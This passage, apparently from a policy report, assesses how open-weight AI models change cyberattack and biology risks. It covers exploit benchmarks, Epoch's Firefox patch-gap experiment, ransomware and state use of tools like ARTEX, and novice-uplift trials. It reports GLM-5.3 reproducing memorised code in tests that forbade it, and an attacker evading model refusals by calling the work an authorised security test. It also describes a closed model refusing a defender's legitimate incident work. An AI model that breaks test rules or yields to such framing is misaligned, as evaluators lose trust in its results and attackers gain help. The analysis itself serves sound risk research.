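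The institute also points out that V8 on its own is easier to attack than a browser, which confines V8 so that taking it over doesn't give access to the rest of the computer. Because the flaws were public, GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even exploits for them.

The security company Irregular found clear signs of this kind of memory when it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one instead of working out what is wrong. Irregular hadn't forbidden this, and had seen closed models do it too. In separate tests that did forbid reproducing code from memory, GLM-5.3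 repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach the right answers.

Memorised code makes GLM-5.3 look better at discovering flaws than it is. Memory helps an attacker only with code the model has seen, but it could still be useful against an organisation that runs old software with well-known flaws.

Irregular also put GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. It refused none and completed three at least once, which is a generous standard for success. In those three, it moved between machines, repaired its tools when they broke and retrieved the target data. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Anthropic's and Irregular's results are consistent if GLM-5.3 is closer to the frontier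 at building a single exploit than at carrying out a long attack. AISI saw the same difference in GLM-5.2.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot released the weights in November.

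UK AISI then tested K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. The institute thinks open models' lag behind closed ones has stayed about the same since July, while open models have become more capable.

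One of the new ranges, "Doing Life", simulates a small company that has followed basic security advice. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the company has turned off weaker ways of logging in (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model finished the hardest range, "Zero Energy".

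With so few runs, three against two shows only that neither model was far ahead. The absolute result matters more than the comparison. "The Last Ones" had no defensive software, so a sceptic could say that K3's single success there is weak evidence about attacks on defended networks. That objection is weaker for "Doing Life", which had antivirus software, but antivirus software can't replace a security team that investigates alarms and removes intruders.

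A successful run cost about $42. If failures cost the same, an attacker with K3.1 Pro's success rate would pay about $140 per success, much less than a company might lose.

Moonshot's reduction doesn't seem to have achieved much, at least for attacks of this kind. K3.1 Pro might have done even better without it, but the version Moonshot offers customers refused none of the institute's tasks. The institute had to have Mythos 5's safeguards switched off to run the comparison.

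### The patch gap and the Firefox experiment

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tried GLM-5.3 on software that about 200 million people were using, rather than on the old flaws used in benchmarks or the invented companies used in ranges.

They took advantage of the patch gap, the time between when a security fix becomes public and when it reaches users. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read its code and see each change. Its developer, Mozilla, often makes a fix public before releasing the update that contains it, and the fix shows where the flaw was. Suppose a fix appears on a Monday and the update ships the following Monday. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit then has five days to use it, and longer against people who put off updating.

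Attackers have long known about this gap, but few could use it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* explains that working backwards from a fix to an exploit took scarce expertise and used to be the slowest part of such an attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits from eight of them.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a similar test of an open model, GLM-5.3. The researchers gave it the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

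The model had to do more than read a fix. In one attempt, it found a fix for a memory bug and used the bug to gain some control inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the file. It diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the page worked. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and that should make further attacks of this kind harder.

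Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. But Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox alone, or more than $16,000 for each of the six versions, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the target. The lone attacker on the RAND scale, with $10,000, could afford several of the attacks but not the research that came first, while a criminal gang could afford both. If somebody published a working set-up, the next attacker might need little more than the $1,000.

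The experiment is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, partly because nobody told GLM-5.3 which flaw to use and it had to attack a whole browser with its normal protections, not one component on its own. The first of the six versions came out a month after Z.ai had announced the model, so the answers probably weren't in its training data. The result is also much easier to connect to harm than a score of 8.34 out of 16, because a criminal would want the stolen file, which can contain passwords or the data that keeps a user logged in to a website.

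Epoch's six out of six can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's eight out of 18, because Epoch counted versions of Firefox and Anthropic counted fixes. An attacker needs only one usable fix in each version. If a model could exploit eight of every 18 fixes, and a new version contained five fixes, the chance of at least one working exploit would be about 95%, assuming the fixes were independent. A model that usually fails on a given flaw can therefore still be dangerous to a program that gets many fixes at once.

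GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on that attempt as well. ExploitBench's flaws all come from V8, Chrome's own engine. The model could take over V8 in the Japanese institute's test but couldn't get through the finished browser, as the institute's warning would suggest. Ament and colleagues don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because an attack might succeed with better instructions or a more capable open model. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate for such a model before its weights came out.

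The experiment also didn't include a real attack. An attacker would have to choose victims, get them to open the page and avoid detection, all of which takes time and money. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall. But their method isn't limited to Firefox. Mythos Preview built complete exploits from 8 of 21 Windows fixes without seeing the source code, which isn't public. Epoch hasn't tested whether an open model can do that.

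### The people behind the tests

Professionals set up all of these tests. The Japanese institute needed them to rescue a failed run, and Epoch needed them to build a realistic target. Some of that work served only to measure the model fairly and keep the attacks away from real computers, so a criminal could skip it. But a criminal would still have to set up the harness, notice when it was failing and supply a way into the network, which the test ranges already include.

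The testers also have their own interests. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, which it criticises in its analysis of GLM-5.3 for publishing the model without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic had worked with the researchers who produced ExploitBench and ExploitGym to measure Mythos Preview, according to its *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. CAISI belongs to a government that accuses Z.ai and Moonshot of copying American models. Z.ai gains customers when its models score well.

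Z.ai and Anthropic are rivals, but they agree that GLM-5.3 can build exploits. Z.ai reports that the model scored about 8.7 out of 16 on ExploitBench, close to the Japanese institute's 8.34, so Anthropic isn't the only source for this finding. Irregular and Epoch also support Anthropic's criticism of GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks, and no company that hosted it for Epoch, including Z.ai, blocked the work on Firefox. Epoch had described that work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Anthropic's claim that its own safeguards held is harder to accept on its evidence alone, since a company that tests its own defences may miss attacks that an outsider would try.

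None of these assessments measured uplift, because they tested models, not people. This matters less than it would in biology, because a model that completes an attack alone has done most of the work that a person would otherwise have to learn to do. But the assessments don't show how many people could get a model to do that. An expert might save weeks, while a beginner might get the 0.61 that the Japanese institute got at first, or might download somebody else's harness and get the 8.34.

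## Have attackers used open models, and has harm followed?

Criminals and state hackers have both used open-weight models in real attacks, and some of those attacks succeeded. But in the best-documented cases, the attackers were already capable, and AI mainly saved them time. None of these cases was a disaster that would have been impossible without an open model. It is hard to tell from the public record how common such attacks are, because people who run a model on their own computers leave few traces of it.

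### A ransomware gang's chats

The most detailed evidence about criminals comes from the leaked internal data of The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang that steals or locks organisations' files and demands payment. In May 2026 somebody offered the data for sale on an underground forum for $10,000 in bitcoin, according to a timeline by the information-sharing group Ransom-ISAC. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* describes leaked conversations between the gang's leaders and the affiliates who carry out attacks with its tools.

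The security company KELA (2026) found members of The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang, discussing Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and uncensored models for coding and other technical work. One member built a control panel in three days by telling an AI what he wanted, but stressed that somebody still had to understand the output and correct it by hand. According to Ransom-ISAC, members shared an uncensored version of Qwen in April and rented a graphics chip for data analysis. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise* describes this as one of the clearer cases of a ransomware gang using language models in its daily work.

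The models probably weren't decisive. The gang had already carried out a major intrusion at a telecommunications company in January, a month before AI models first appear in Ransom-ISAC's timeline. Without AI, it could have written its software more slowly or paid someone else to do it.

Some of the gang's affiliates also used commercial AI services. In October the security company SOCRadar described a Russian-speaking hacker who worked with affiliates of The Gentlemen and of another gang, INC, against about 62 organisations. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that a person wrote the instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while AI agents broke into the systems. The agents accessed models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to closed and open models from many companies.

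When a model refused, the hacker described the work as an authorised security test instead of switching to another model. SOCRadar concluded that reused passwords helped the attackers most. At one victim, a single password gave access to servers, backups and security software. A gang could do all this without AI, but it would need more people to handle as many victims.

### ARTEX

The best-known AI tool used by state hackers is ARTEX, a free program that an anonymous developer published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. It is designed for penetration testing, which means attacking a network to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. Some of its agents split an attack into steps, and others carry them out. ARTEX is a harness without a model of its own, so users have to connect it to one.

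The security company CrowdStrike reported on 29 October that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX with DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. The group also targeted semiconductor, defence and nuclear organisations in the United States. CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine compromises, according to Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026).

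The attacks succeeded against nine of more than 200 targets, a rate below 5 per cent, but those nine included several governments. People coordinated the campaign, and a state-backed group could have attacked the same ministries without AI, as such groups had done for years. ARTEX probably let the group run many more attacks at once. One server directed attacks on targets in at least 14 countries within 11 days.

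This is the strongest public case of a state-linked group using a model with public weights, but the public weights may not have mattered. Vapor Panda may have downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for DeepSeek's own service. If it used the service, DeepSeek could see the requests, and a closed Chinese model of similar ability would have worked just as well. The findings come from CrowdStrike alone, and no government or victim has confirmed them.

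*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) argues that other ARTEX attacks also relied on open-weight models of middling ability. Its examples include breaches at seven South Korean financial institutions in September and October. The attackers found web services that exposed too much customer data and queried them in bulk. A competent programmer could have automated the same queries without a language model, so the model again helped by saving time and labour.

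Microsoft has since named six Chinese and North Korean groups that use ARTEX. It found that some attacks went from the first probe to privileged access within minutes, but that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, according to Faisal's *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) reports that in one attack, on the software company ConnectWise, hackers tried to sign in to the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In December, US officials tied ARTEX to breaches of CIA and FBI systems, according to Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026).

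Those breaches are serious, but the attackers may not have used open-weight models. ARTEX also works with closed models, so knowing that an attacker used it isn't enough to tell which kind of model they ran it with.

ARTEX has been as hard to recall as a model's weights. Its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October, but an English translation appeared there the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet between June and late November, and that 90 per cent first appeared after the removal. New pages rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), the FBI has warned that copies and a paid edition are still in use, and one copy contained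 a backdoor.

Many of those control pages belong to researchers and professional testers, and the count includes some twice because they moved to a new address. The removal didn't prevent the growth, but it didn't necessarily cause it either, because news about the attacks probably also attracted users.

### Prototypes, adverts and forum talk

Much of what people cite as misuse of open models isn't an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment was a laboratory prototype with no victims. Criminal chatbots are products, and an advert for one is evidence that somebody hopes to sell it, but not that anyone has used it in an attack.

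Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that people on Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 within about a week of its June 2026 release. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own restrictions. Criminals already sold malicious chatbots, stolen access to AI services and prompts that defeat safeguards, and an analyst at the security company Halcyon expected them to build their own versions of these tools on GLM-5.2. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that many of the AI-made exploits and malware seen in real use "just aren't that good right now", and that few criminals had the skill to use AI at scale.

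In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, real malware that sent requests for code to Google's Gemini, a closed model, while it was running. Google judged that most attackers were using AI to assist people rather than replace them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, dismissed the report as publicity for Google's AI. He accepted that AI could speed up simple tasks, but not that it could carry out a whole attack. That view was reasonable in February, but it was weakened that autumn, when AI agents broke into networks for ransomware gangs.

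### Why closed models dominate the record

Developers of closed models can see how customers use them. Three Anthropic employees analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). They recorded 13,873 uses of known attack techniques from summaries of each account's activity.

| What the account holders used Claude for | Share of accounts |
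|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Hiding code or files from defenders | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 56% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The sample also can't show how common misuse is, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts they had enough information about, and Anthropic catches only some of the people who misuse Claude.

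Nobody can do a similar study of models that attackers run privately. Most of the known cases came to light because attackers were careless, so more careful attackers may be missing from the record. The Gentlemen lost control of their chats, Vapor Panda's server exposed its files, and SOCRadar found its evidence in an open directory. Researchers learned about the hacker in Ethiopia because he kept his working files and edited his CV on a machine he had broken into.

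A small number of known cases with open models is weak evidence of how often criminals use them. Suppose 1,000 criminals misuse a closed model, and its developer catches and reports 300 of them. Another 1,000 run open models privately, and ten make a mistake that exposes them. The public record would contain thirty times as many cases with closed models, although equal numbers of criminals used each kind. But it would also contain ten cases with open models if only 20 criminals used them and half made such a mistake.

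Attackers also had good reasons to stay with closed models, which were more capable and often easy to fool, as the hacker in Ethiopia found. Until mid-2026, open models were worse at long tasks.

The harm from an attack is easier to detect than the model the attacker used. A company usually notices when its files are locked, for example. If privately run models were causing a great deal of extra damage, the total number of serious breaches should rise, even if investigators couldn't explain why. Total breach numbers are therefore a useful check on predictions about open models, although they don't separate attacks that used open models from attacks that used closed ones.

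### The predictions of 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". They said AI was making attacks easier and shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. Uren agreed, but thought at the time that open models sped up experts' work and couldn't run fully automated campaigns.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe went further that month, days after GLM-5.2 came out. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argued that attackers had held back from using the best AI agents because the companies that ran them kept logs, which could later expose an attacker's methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, he wrote, because anyone could run it on eight chips "in a warehouse somewhere" and easily train it to agree to any request.

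Saxe expected criminals to start selling private access to open models, as they already sell stolen passwords. He also expected teams of AI agents to take over much of the work of breaking into networks and moving around inside them, probably before the end of the year. He wanted defenders to get the best closed models quickly, even if some attackers got them too, because defenders had so far fixed newly found flaws faster than attackers had exploited them. He didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI more tightly.

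Nathan Lambert, by contrast, wrote in early October, about a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He thought attacks would have increased faster, but without a sudden change. In his view, GLM-5.3 had already reached the feared level of ability, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that people who warned about open models were "set up to be wrong" because they were in effect predicting unprecedented damage to computer systems.

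Two weeks or so later, companies and governments were rushing to fix several of the most serious software flaws in years.

### Black October

The most serious flaws were in PHP, a programming language that runs more than 70 per cent of websites by some estimates. An attacker could use these flaws to take control of a web server before fixes came out on 21 October. The Netherlands, France, Denmark and Finland took some government sites offline as a precaution, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026).

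AI played a large part in exposing these flaws, but *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a security audit had already found one of them in 2024. PHP's developers couldn't agree on a fix, and nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws after an AI-assisted review, and PHP's developers made fixing them their top priority. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them.

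The models involved were closed. Calif and Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon (Silcock, 2026, *Is this the new cyber normal?*). Calif was working with OpenAI under a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). That may be true, but other people had found one of the flaws two years earlier, and AI mainly showed how dangerous it was.

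Other flaws in the wave have no clear link to AI. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) credits a researcher known as joaxcar with finding one of the worst, in the software-development platform GitLab. GitLab knew of no attacks that used it as of 22 October.

Open models may have played a larger part in what attackers did next. Calif accidentally published a video that gave away details of the PHP flaws, and another company released the fix several hours early. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said that attempts to exploit the flaws rose from thousands before disclosure to millions within hours. GLM-5.3 worked back from a fix to an exploit with Firefox, so an open model could have helped attackers do the same with PHP. But the attempts don't show which model, if any, an attacker used, and many of them may have failed.

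The evidence of harm is mixed. Reuters surveyed 16 insurers, technology companies and firms that help victims of attacks, and several reported two to five times their usual caseload in October. The head of one of them, Sygnia, said it turned away as many companies in one day as in the first half of the year. But the security company Rapid7 found that incidents had risen by 41 per cent while serious breaches held steady, and two others, Sophos and Huntress, saw no change in the number of breaches. Some companies may have called for help because they were worried about the PHP flaws, even though nobody had broken in.

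The theft of about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October shows how easily people can overstate AI's role in an attack. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, who used fake job interviews and tampered software to reach employees' computers. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found "no public evidence" that they used AI to break in. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said the attackers used AI to study some of the company's code, cutting months of work to a day. Even if he is right, nothing ties the theft to an open model. North Korean hackers had stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange in 2025 with similar methods.

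### How the predictions did

Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by his claim but said he was "nervous about it". He still distinguished between technology companies having to work very hard and public infrastructure failing, and thought only the first had happened. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe, and admitted that "fine" was too mild a word for anyone who hadn't expected turbulence.

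| Prediction | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will make attacks faster (Five Eyes, June) | Supported by Microsoft's findings on ARTEX |
| AI agents will do much of the work of breaking into networks (Saxe, June) | Correct, though people still supervised them in the best-documented cases |
| Attackers will move to private models to avoid logs (Saxe, June) | Only partly supported: some ransomware affiliates were still using commercial services in October |
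| An open model as capable as Mythos will mean more attacks but no sudden change (Lambert, October) | Consistent with most breach figures, less so with some responders' caseloads |

The warnings of disaster haven't come true so far. Lambert quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. But open models as capable as Mythos had been available for only about three months by December, and some forecasts extend beyond December. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a mid-October conference where many people expected the internet to become severely hostile within six to twelve months.

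GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect guide to what an open Mythos would have done in April, because defenders had been using Mythos to find flaws for more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In April, attackers would have had an equally capable model before any of that work. A calm September may therefore be a result of the head start rather than evidence that it was unnecessary. Lambert's claim about April is still untested, and the evidence better fits his broader claim that open models speed up attacks without transforming them.

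### Open models in defence

Defenders use open models too. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent accidentally attacked Hugging Face during a test, taking tens of thousands of automated actions and reaching some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its response. The model did work that a closed model had refused, and Hugging Face didn't have to send stolen credentials and other sensitive records to an outside company. Andrew Ng argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the case shows open models make defence easier.

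Hugging Face might not have needed an open model if it had been cleared to use a closed one for defensive work. Anthropic has a programme that lets approved security professionals do work its safeguards would otherwise block. But a company under attack may not have time to apply and may not want to share its records with anyone.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt, according to The Next Web.

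Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports Papadatos where organisations are slow to install fixes. In September, attackers began exploiting a different GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get the October fix. PHP's developers no longer release fixes for the oldest versions, which researchers found at 758,000 internet addresses.

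Attackers can also succeed by using flaws that defenders have had months to fix. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a hacker who used six AI tools to steal more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other secrets from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University. He got in through a flaw made public almost a year earlier, in December 2025. The logs that revealed the thefts covered only ten days.

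Delangue's argument applies better to the companies and volunteers who write and fix software. A small firm with no security staff is unlikely to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers or know what to ask it. Such a firm would benefit more if its suppliers built AI into the products it already uses and installed fixes automatically. Saxe similarly thinks the security industry hasn't yet built products that make good use of what the models can do.

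## Does AI help untrained people do dangerous biology?

So far, AI has helped untrained people much more with biology questions on a computer than with laboratory work. Novices with the best models of mid-2025 did slightly better than experts on a hard virology test. In an eight-week laboratory trial, novices with similar models were no more likely to complete the main work than novices with only the internet. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, and models have improved a lot since.

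Most of these studies used closed models, but they still matter for open ones because a model's ability to help a novice doesn't depend on who controls its weights. By most estimates, open models trail closed ones by less than a year, so the best open models of late 2026 are probably at least as capable overall as the closed models in the 2025 trials. The gap in biology may be different.

### How an uplift study works

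An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who have only web search. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, because people who chose the AI might also be more motivated or better informed.

Harmless stand-in tasks can't fully test whether someone could carry out a biological attack. Participants may produce a harmless virus in a laboratory using methods that resemble those for a dangerous one, but success doesn't show that they could obtain or handle a dangerous virus. They may instead write a plan for an attack, but a plan that impresses a reader could still fail in practice.

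The people who score the work shouldn't know which group it came from, because their expectations might affect the scores. But researchers can't hide from participants whether they have an AI, and those who have one may work with more confidence.

A study also needs enough successes to compare. Suppose five of 100 people succeed without a model and ten of 100 succeed with one. The model may have doubled the success rate, but luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. This is a serious problem in biology, where few novices succeed.

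### Early planning exercises

The first trials tested planning. In 2024 RAND reported on 15 teams that had planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and their refusals hindered the teams.

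OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. Models have improved so much since then that these two studies are of little use for judging the risk today, but later work has also suggested that trained people gain more than beginners.

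### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest laboratory trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, so they knew some theory.

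An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, which made them more like an unguarded open model than an ordinary commercial service. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, then 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

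Participants first practised measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A final task tested whether they could measure genetic material. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the stock list included materials they didn't need. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Couriers who took no part in the scoring collected and mixed the two groups' samples.

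| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Success rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

The models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to measure a modest effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without them. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

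Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. People with models grew cells about six days sooner on average. More of them also succeeded at this task, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a measure chosen in advance.

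The participants weren't very impressed by the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with models found them less helpful by the eighth week than in the second, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped. Among those with models, heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users. 40% of this group never sent a model a photograph.

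The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered the trial publicly before it began, which makes it harder to change the main measure to get a convenient result. They later relaxed the standard for producing a virus, but they did so before they knew which group anyone was in.

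### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found much larger gains on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who worked mainly at the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks.

Ten of the novices came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long task, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could use models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

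People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Overall, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose by a factor of 4.16. The plausible range is 2.63 to 6.87, so the effect is large even at the low end. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe the odds ratio as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure.

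One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio with the Center for AI Safety. AI companies now use it to check their own models. Its questions, often with images, cover practical problems that come up in virology experiments. Candidates must pick out every true statement from a list and no false ones. Someone with a 75% chance of judging each statement correctly would get a five-statement question right only about 24% of the time, so a low score doesn't mean that a candidate knows little.

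| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with web search | 5% |
| Expert virologists with web search | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 47% |
| Claude Mythos 5 alone | 56% |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't consult colleagues, so their score may understate what they could do in their own laboratories. Even so, the models' lead is large. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

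On most of the tests, the best models alone also outperformed novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some people were probably overruling good advice. Overruling a model is sensible when it is often wrong, but leads to worse answers when the model is more accurate than its user.

Models didn't help on one set, a long virology task. People with models scored 53% and people without them 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that giving every participant the key scientific paper removed the models' main advantage, which was finding the information. But the result is hard to interpret because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

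About 90% of the people with models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards, so an open model without safeguards might have added little on these tasks to what closed models already provided in 2025. Some developers have since tightened their safeguards, so open models may now add more. For example, Anthropic added filters that block advanced biology research for ordinary users when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

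### Why the two studies disagree

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the laboratory and computer results. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory work by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people who had them should have finished, but only four did.

A test asks clear questions with definite answers, which a model can often supply. The novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, do the lab work themselves and get many steps right in a row. A model that greatly improves someone's test answers may therefore improve their chance of finishing an experiment much less.

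The models also gave bad advice, so poor lab technique doesn't explain all of these results. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the chats and notebooks from Active Site's trial. They focused on a part of the DNA task that needs no practical skill: choosing the right pieces from a list and a suitable way to join them.

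Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials. By their last attempt, only 29 were using a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, which made it look as though most had failed at the lab work, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces.

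If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Practical skill mattered too, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, at least for tasks where bad advice held people back. But their evidence covers only the models' advice, and nobody has yet studied a new group of novices following it in a laboratory.

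### Planning with newer models

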